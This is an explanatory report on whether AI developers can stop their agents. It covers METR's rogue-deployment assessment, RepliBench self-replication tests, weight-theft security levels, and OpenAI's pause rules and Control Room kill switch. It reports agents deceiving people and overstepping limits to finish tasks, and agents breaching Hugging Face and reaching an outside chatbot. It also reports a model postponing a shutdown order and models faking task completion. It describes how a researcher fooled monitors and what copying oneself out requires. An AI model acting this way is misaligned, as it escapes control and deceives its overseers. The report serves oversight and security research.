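Large AI developers run many agents on their own computers for ordinary work such as writing code, so a few extra ones might not stand out. Agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission are called a rogue deployment. The first step in stopping them is noticing them, and a developer that halts all the work it knows about will miss them. Once staff find the agents, they can still cut off the computers, because the company controls the hardware.

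Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to computers its operator does not control, defeats the third step. The developer may know about the copy and may have decided to stop it, but cannot do so alone. The fourth step fails too, because shutting down one outside machine achieves little if another copy can start elsewhere. People stealing the weights creates the same problem, even if the model is not inclined to resist shutdown.

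### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR assessed whole companies so that it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a model release.

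The assessment is organized around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which an agent would need to stay hidden from people looking for it. The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

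METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as though they had finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misconduct, which would include Anthropic's blackmail tests. It drew mainly on system cards, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating by agents in its own evaluations. On this evidence, an agent would be more likely to start a rogue deployment to get a task done than to gain power for its own sake.

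The findings on opportunity were mixed. The companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behavior, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. None of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which would give monitors similar material to read, so METR judged that those models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

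This protection lasts only while models keep reasoning in writing and the writing stays informative. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which is some reassurance that models don't write it to satisfy monitors. Later in the year, though, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

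Both of those conditions assume that the company is already trying to stop the AI. An active investigation begins only after somebody suspects something, and a shutdown gets high priority only after somebody with authority decides it should. METR's conclusion is therefore reassuring about whether a company could carry out a stop in early 2026, but less reassuring about whether it would notice the need for one. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorized activity weeks before they began stopping the runs that led to the Hugging Face breach.

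### The forecast and what followed

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months because capabilities were advancing so fast, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Four months after the assessment window closed, a group of agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the number of agents at about a thousand. The attack only partly tests METR's forecast, because OpenAI had started those runs itself and reported no resistance when it ended them.

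Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, expects groups hundreds of times larger if the big companies automate their research. He told senators that people would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on. If he is right, a company might still be able to shut down any agent it identified but would have much more trouble telling which agents had permission to run.

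Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argued in October that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misconduct from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in system logs. In one case he links to, an OpenAI agent reached a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

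Rein warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them. He wants companies to treat the systems that record and display an agent's behavior as critical to security, and to treat the agent's own transcripts as untrusted. The METR researcher's success against Anthropic's monitors supports his warning, because it took a capable person only modest effort and did not require a future superintelligent model.

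### How far the companies controlled the assessment

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability:

- Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of non-public information about itself.
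- Companies could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

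Because companies could withdraw silently, the public would not know if a fifth company had taken part and then pulled out. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits.

The limits affect some conclusions more than others. The finding that the companies' agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment is easier to trust, because no company would have lobbied for it. The companies had more reason to welcome the finding that they could shut such a deployment down, and it rests partly on confidential details of their monitoring that other researchers can't check.

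### Later reviews of Anthropic

In early 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misconduct was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which might be less informative if the model could tell it was being tested.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that the January incident, which Anthropic missed until August, involved an early version of the same model. That version was not in public use, so the incident doesn't contradict METR's point, but it makes a few weeks without a reported major incident weaker evidence of safety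 than they seemed.

In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The distinction matters for stopping an AI because a company can end a rogue deployment on its own computers even if it discovers it late, but it can't recall weights that have been copied elsewhere.

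For both kinds of threat, Anthropic argues that it would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from internal use if the misalignment was known or appeared only in certain contexts. If the misalignment was both unknown and pervasive, it rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely." Its overall case therefore depends heavily on a separate claim that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to be present. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and recognize tests more often.

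In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but learning whether Anthropic's staff could find and stop a hidden agent would require testing them, as the METR researcher tested the monitors.

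METR had much better access for its next assessment of Anthropic, published in November, but that assessment was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is understandable, but it would also apply to many details of how a company runs and monitors its agents. An evaluator with inside access may therefore learn whether a company's stop procedures work and still be unable to show anyone else the evidence.

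### Measuring whether a model could copy itself

Researchers were measuring models' ability to survive outside a developer's control well before the 2026 incidents. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new challenges in the outside world. Besides a way to move its weights, a model would need computers to run the copy on and someone to pay for them.

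The UK's AI Security Institute divided the problem into four parts in 2025. UK AISI's *RepliBench* tests each part separately, in a sandbox and with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The models of the time did well on some parts and poorly on others:

| What a model would have to do | How the models did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Obtain its own weights | Succeeded against simple security, but struggled with more realistic defenses |
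| Obtain money or computing power | Good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but failed completely at identity checks |
| Run copies of itself on new computers | Struggled |
| Keep the copies running and out of human control | Struggled to set up anything robust and lasting |

The full *RepliBench* benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 groups, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks. *RepliBench* counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of them would pass about half the time.

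This way of scoring a model suits the danger, even if it sounds generous, because one copy outside is enough to put the model beyond an ordinary shutdown. But in a real company, nine failed attempts would give the security team nine chances to notice, and the benchmark doesn't count those against the model.

*RepliBench* concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. UK AISI considered failure on the separate tasks useful evidence of safety, because a model that can't do them probably can't replicate by itself. A model that passes every task might still be unable to combine them, since the benchmark doesn't test the whole sequence.

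The reassuring half of this result is out of date, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures don't reliably predict what a model released in late 2026 would be unable to do. UK AISI expected scores on the identity checks to improve substantially as image generation got better. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* then found that self-replication capabilities were increasing fast, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The agents that METR assessed in February and March 2026 could complete some software projects that would take experts weeks.

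### Ability, inclination and simulated tests

A model that can copy itself may never try to. In its account of RepliBench, UK AISI suggested that the main barrier to escape in the real world might be models' lack of capability rather than lack of motivation. It pointed to experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights out. A year later, METR gave little weight to that sort of evidence and found no known case of an agent seizing long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

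The July incidents weakly support METR's view. None of the three organizations involved reported an agent copying its own weights out, but the agents' tasks gave them no reason to do so. An agent with a long-running job and facing a credible threat of shutdown would be a better test, and Omohundro's argument about unfinished tasks suggests that it might behave differently.

Evaluators could place an agent under a stop order in a simulation, but they would then have to work out whether the agent believed the simulation was real. In the RepliBench trials, some models noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to complete a task. Others claimed to have finished without doing anything. UK AISI warned that such behavior could distort the results. A model may therefore score low on a task it is able to do.

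Newer models seem to let suspicion of a test influence their behavior more often. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behavior. It found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

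Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, which would hide a willingness to escape. It might also treat the exercise as a game and do things it would never do to a real company. Nobody can correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

Researchers can use a sandbox to measure whether a model can start a copy of itself, but even if the model believes the simulation is real, they can't learn how long the copy would last against people trying to find it. If the model rented computers from a real company, an employee there might notice the strange account and close it, or might not notice for months. A sandbox has no such employee unless the researchers simulate one, and the test ends when they end it.

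## Security studies of weight theft and copies that cannot be recalled

Even if a model never copies itself, somebody can steal its weights and run it on computers its developer can't reach. Halting all of the developer's own servers would not affect the stolen copy.

### Why a stolen copy is out of reach

Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original behind, so the developer may not notice. The thief can then make more copies and pass them on. A stolen aircraft, by contrast, is a single object. Its owner can see that it is gone, it has to land when fuel runs low, and pursuers can find it and bring it down, as the US Air Force did with its runaway Reaper.

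*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are a valuable target. Training a leading model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing, with reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip all of this, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which they might be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

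The thief also escapes the developer's control over how people use the model. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, run alongside a model, and a thief has no reason to run them. Developers train other safeguards into the model, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that people who obtain or modify the weights may be able to remove those too.

Misuse on the developer's own servers is much easier to end. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorized access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic was slow to notice, but it contained the problem within 90 minutes of getting a tip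 in April 2026. Closing off access was enough because nobody had taken the weights.

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. It listed 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights and had the experts judge which attackers could use each one. It used the results to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at each level should be able to withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

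| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
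| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but they are much less exact than the reliability standard for a flight termination system. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart the attackers specified for that level, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also describes its lists of measures as information for security teams, not a standard that a company can comply with.

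RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a developer whose model becomes such a target can't be sure that nobody else can run it, however much it spends on security.

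### The main kinds of protection

Keeping fewer copies is the simplest protection. RAND considers it critical to put all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that. A single badly protected copy can undo strong security everywhere else. Fewer copies also make an ordinary stop easier. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to track down the last checkpoint of its research model. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of an industry group working on SL5 said AI developers' staff sometimes still had weights on their laptops. That falls short of SL2, which requires companies to keep weights only on servers.

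RAND's experts disagreed about how strictly to limit access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company sharply cuts the number of people authorized to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that companies can ease the conflict by giving researchers restricted software interfaces, since most work with a model doesn't require reading out all its weights. A company can also require two people to approve any access, as Anthropic does.

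Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to compute with unencrypted weights. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model runs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for chips that decrypt data internally and encrypt it again before it leaves. They found that commercial AI chips still fell short of what SL5 needs, and that their makers' security assumptions excluded physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so companies that want them by the end of the decade have to press chipmakers now.

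Limits on outgoing data could still protect the weights after an attacker has got past other defenses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Leading models take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Slowing outgoing data makes the weights take longer to copy out, which gives the company more time to notice the theft and stop it.

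Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting the connection physically, so that the limit would hold even if other security measures failed. Transfers above the limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

Limiting how much data can leave also affects users, because a model's answers are data. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a possible compromise that relies on text generally being easier to compress than weights. The most capable model would give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply for the user. A company could then set a much tighter output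 limit on the model it most wanted to protect.

These measures protect a developer's know-how less well than they protect its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. Anyone who learned them would still have to train a model, which is much harder than running a stolen one. But the original developer would have no control over that new model, even if it stopped its own.

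### What developers promise

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to RAND's security levels in their published policies, but neither promises to reach the higher levels regardless of what competitors do.

Anthropic introduced its current protections in May 2025 under the name ASL-3, a level on its own scale rather than RAND's. They include more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a government were out of scope under the policy then in force. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, but can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

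Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy went further by setting a stop condition in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

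The two companies' policies compare as follows:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Google DeepMind's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited skills or resources cause severe harm with chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2 with extra measures |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate level |
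| Automate AI research | Ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its own AI development | Roughly SL4 | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly reasons that strict security achieves little when a comparable model is available with weaker protection. This reasoning is persuasive when a thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere. It is much less so for the company with the most capable model, because a state would most want that company's weights and nobody can steal an equivalent from a competitor.

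Google DeepMind's reasons for choosing SL2 with extra measures, which it calls SL2+, are also open to question. It argues that the people whom a model would help most with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable thief could leak the weights, and then those people could use the model too. The extra measures, aimed at insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, reduce this risk but might not stop a state.

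METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI. But a written policy gives limited insight into how a company handles a particular set of weights. OpenAI, for example, locked away its research model's weights only after agents using the model had broken into Hugging Face.

Outside reviewers welcome the higher security targets but doubt that they are binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic naming SL4 but objects that the company's goals are not commitments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the new security standard an improvement but finds the section on governance thin. It also notes that the framework relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

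These reviewers can assess the policies but not the security itself. The speaker in the 2025 talk could only estimate which level the leading developers had reached, because none of them had disclosed it publicly. Companies have good reason not to, since a detailed account of their defenses would help an attacker. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap for that reason, though it shows the full version to its full-time employees and board. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a developer's own statements about whether it could still stop every copy of its model.

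### The cost to research speed

Strict security slows down the people who build the models. They may have to wait for approval to use the weights, work in guarded rooms and do without outside software. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those its experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Google DeepMind doesn't recommend more than SL2+ security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, even though states might want to steal them. It argues that automated defenses and social adaptation would limit the harm, so stronger security is probably not worth slowing innovation. It does recommend stronger security for a model that could automate AI research, because a thief could use the model to quickly develop far more powerful systems.

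There is little evidence on how much extreme security would reduce productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to build small versions of its main research systems under extreme security and measure the effect on productivity. In May, the company postponed the first phase to focus on more immediate improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and was testing how much they slowed work, but it published no figures. It had not put much effort into the physical security that an isolated network would need.

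RAND is more optimistic about computers that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could build very secure ones today with proven technology. But these computers would have fixed software and limited connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Researchers who change a model every day would find those restrictions much harder to accept. Anthropic plans to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

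Training could be harder still to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining each protected group of machines that handles weights to a single facility. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on storage devices. They acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible, and they ask for evidence that long-distance connections can be made secure enough to use instead.

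They wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants those companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of the public's. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider against which many of the same defenses should work, but it leaves specific measures for later versions. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also worked on RAND's study, calls for a national effort to reach that level.

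Anyone waiting for strict security to become cheaper may wait too long. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams, or dramatically accelerate it, as soon as early 2027. It aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027, and the task force's target is at least a year later. If this happens that early, companies will have to choose between slowing their research and running their most valuable models with weaker protection than they recommend.

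### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes a model as hard to stop later as if everyone had stolen it. RAND left these models out of its study because securing particular copies of something already public has no value.

People who run an open-weight model can turn off their own copies, but nobody can turn off every copy. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that postponed a genuine shutdown order in one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, is a current example. Its developer could release a version that stops more reliably, but people who had already downloaded the old one could keep using it.

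In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models set off a public dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft had called on policymakers to promote open weights instead. The coalition's letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which developers can study, modify and improve. That software supports most of the internet, and the US military relies on it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers, including OpenAI, which joined later. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had already told reporters that "having more models is a good thing," according to Fortune.

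The signers also pointed out that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and people can misuse them. They argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It also thought that banning US businesses from using them would do little for safety, since criminals and terrorists would ignore the ban. But it disputed the claim that openness necessarily favors defenders. It argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. It also noted that developers can't withdraw weights after releasing them.

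The signers are right that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control, as the leaks that RAND describes show. But a developer that publishes a model's weights has certainly lost control of it, which is only a risk with a closed model. The comparison with software is also weaker for stopping a model. Open-source developers can fix a flaw and most users will want the fix, but somebody who uses a model for its dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old version.

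A developer can't recall weights once it has released them, so it has to make its stop decision before release. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to publish a model's weights if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that the decision doesn't rest on assumptions about which kind is safer. It acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, because people anywhere can download a model released in a country that doesn't require testing. Anthropic thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because doing so would be in China's own interest.

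## Operating procedures and kill-switch designs

A developer can get better at stopping the copies of an AI system on its own computers, though it can't recall weights that someone has stolen or published. OpenAI rewrote its procedures after the Hugging Face breach, and other organizations have built or proposed kill switches, which are mechanisms for halting an AI system on command. A kill switch can work through software or chips, or by cutting the power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) surveys these efforts and notes that no physical off button exists, because the most capable systems run across many computers with no single plug to pull.

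Three questions help in judging a kill-switch design: whether it depends on anything the AI system can reach, whether it covers every copy of the system, and whether anyone has tested it. A flight termination system does well on all three because it works independently of the vehicle's other systems, there is only one vehicle to stop, and engineers have to demonstrate its reliability.

### OpenAI's rules for pausing a run

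After the breach, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had mostly covered internal coding work, to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The monitors look for signs of misconduct such as deception, data theft and sabotage, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting them. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

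OpenAI was still developing some of its other measures when it described them. Most have a rough equivalent in flight testing:

| OpenAI's measure | Status when announced | Closest flight-test practice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors page staff day and night about severe alerts | In use | The control room watches telemetry throughout the test |
| Staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false | In use | The crew stops when the aircraft exceeds a limit on the test card, or when critical data drop out |
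| Software ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page | In development | The Shadow drone's termination system engages after an hour without contact |
| Staff can halt every evaluation of a given type, or every agent of a given type | In development | A "knock it off" call at Edwards stops all aircraft in the test from maneuvering |
| A response plan defines who may pause a run, isolate systems and approve a restart | In development | Anyone on the crew may abort, but only a commander may approve a restart |

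Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, once a severe alert has come in, staff can continue only if they have evidence that nothing is wrong. Flight testers, by contrast, usually stop because they see a sign of danger, such as a dive steeper than the test card allows. Flight testing's rules on missing data partly follow the same principle as OpenAI's rule. OpenAI applies it to behavior that staff can see but can't explain, which makes sense for AI agents because their intentions are harder to measure than a dive angle.

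The rule might have changed the outcome on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a run and let the run continue. Under the rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which it was not. But they might still have dismissed the activity as part of the assigned work. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. The list includes unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries. It would serve some of the same purposes as a test card.

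OpenAI's default is still to let a run continue until an alert arrives. The rule at Edwards is stricter, because losing a key safety measurement is enough to end a test. OpenAI's August description of its rule doesn't cover what happens to a run if its monitor stops working. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI capabilities. If she is right, a rule that stops a run only after an alert will miss some of the most important cases.

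Half an hour is also a long time compared with the three to five seconds a person needs to decide to end a rocket's flight, but it would have been a large improvement in July. OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 on July 19. According to its chronology, the agents read the company's stored secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. A pause by 12:33 would have prevented both.

Pausing an AI system is usually easier than pausing an aircraft. The Society of Flight Test Engineers tells test teams to call "stand by" when they need more time, which means the crew should hold steady and not begin the next action. The aircraft must keep flying and burning fuel while the team thinks. A paused agent does nothing, so its operators can take as long as they like. The main exception is an agent that is halfway through changing a live system, which an abrupt stop could leave broken.

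OpenAI's plan gives ordinary staff less authority than flight testing does. Staff who are paged may end an experiment, but other employees who notice misconduct are supposed to escalate it. At the 53rd Wing, anyone in the control room can abort an unsafe test. The difference matters because an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, weeks before any alert. The paged group also includes research staff, who may want the run to finish, whereas the Air Force keeps people with a vested interest off its safety review boards. An internal group of safety leaders and a board committee provide separate oversight at OpenAI, but neither is likely to resolve an alert in half an hour.

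### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 without understanding what had gone wrong, but it became more careful after the breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its most capable models in research runs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. By August 18, a significant number of jobs using its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety research had priority.

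For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff with limited access to a model trained for very long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs. It then restored limited access and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. This is close to the Air Force Test Center's rule that a team must explain an unexpected event before resuming. The Air Force also specifies how senior whoever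 approves the restart must be. OpenAI had not yet decided this for incidents of misconduct by models.

### A claim in hindsight and a real trial

OpenAI claimed in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents among the material it uses to test its monitors, along with simulated attacks, audits of current activity and attempts by testers to defeat the system. Recorded incidents help confirm that a monitor would catch the same thing again, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds of misconduct.

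After a page goes out, somebody still has to stop the run. In early September, OpenAI wrote to two Democratic members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities," according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company eventually wanted shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe issues, but that people still made the decision for now.

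On September 20, less than three weeks after the letter, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, an incident Rein also cites. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that monitoring flagged the incident within minutes and that OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, and staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert. The company then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

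The monitoring worked well, but staff took about two and a half hours to pause the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they should have paused it about two hours earlier. The delay would not have mattered much if staff had received the day's warning that OpenAI claims for the Hugging Face breach. On July 19, the same delay would have left only ten minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

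### A central switch for research

In November, OpenAI announced a system that addresses this weakness. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room stops a job. When a monitor or a person decides to stop the job, Control Room receives its identifying number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay further.

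An agent under Control Room can't take another step unless the model produces more output, so refusing that output stops the agent without its cooperation. This does not undo what the agent has already done, so staff would still have to remove any accounts or files it left behind.

Control Room also stops jobs if it fails. If the service breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it until the service is working again. Engineers call this failing closed, and the Shadow drone's termination system works on the same principle. This is sensible for a system that might resist shutdown, because disabling the switch would also stop the agent. However, an ordinary fault could halt a large part of the company's research.

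OpenAI has applied this protection to all research on its most capable models and is extending it to other research. Its public products run on a separate, more centralized system with its own means of taking models offline. Neither system can take a stolen copy offline. Legitimate copies can also be hard to shut down. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run in data centers around the world, that engineers design these centers to avoid single points of failure, and that a developer may not control all of them. The redundancy that keeps a service running when one data center loses power also makes the service harder to turn off everywhere.

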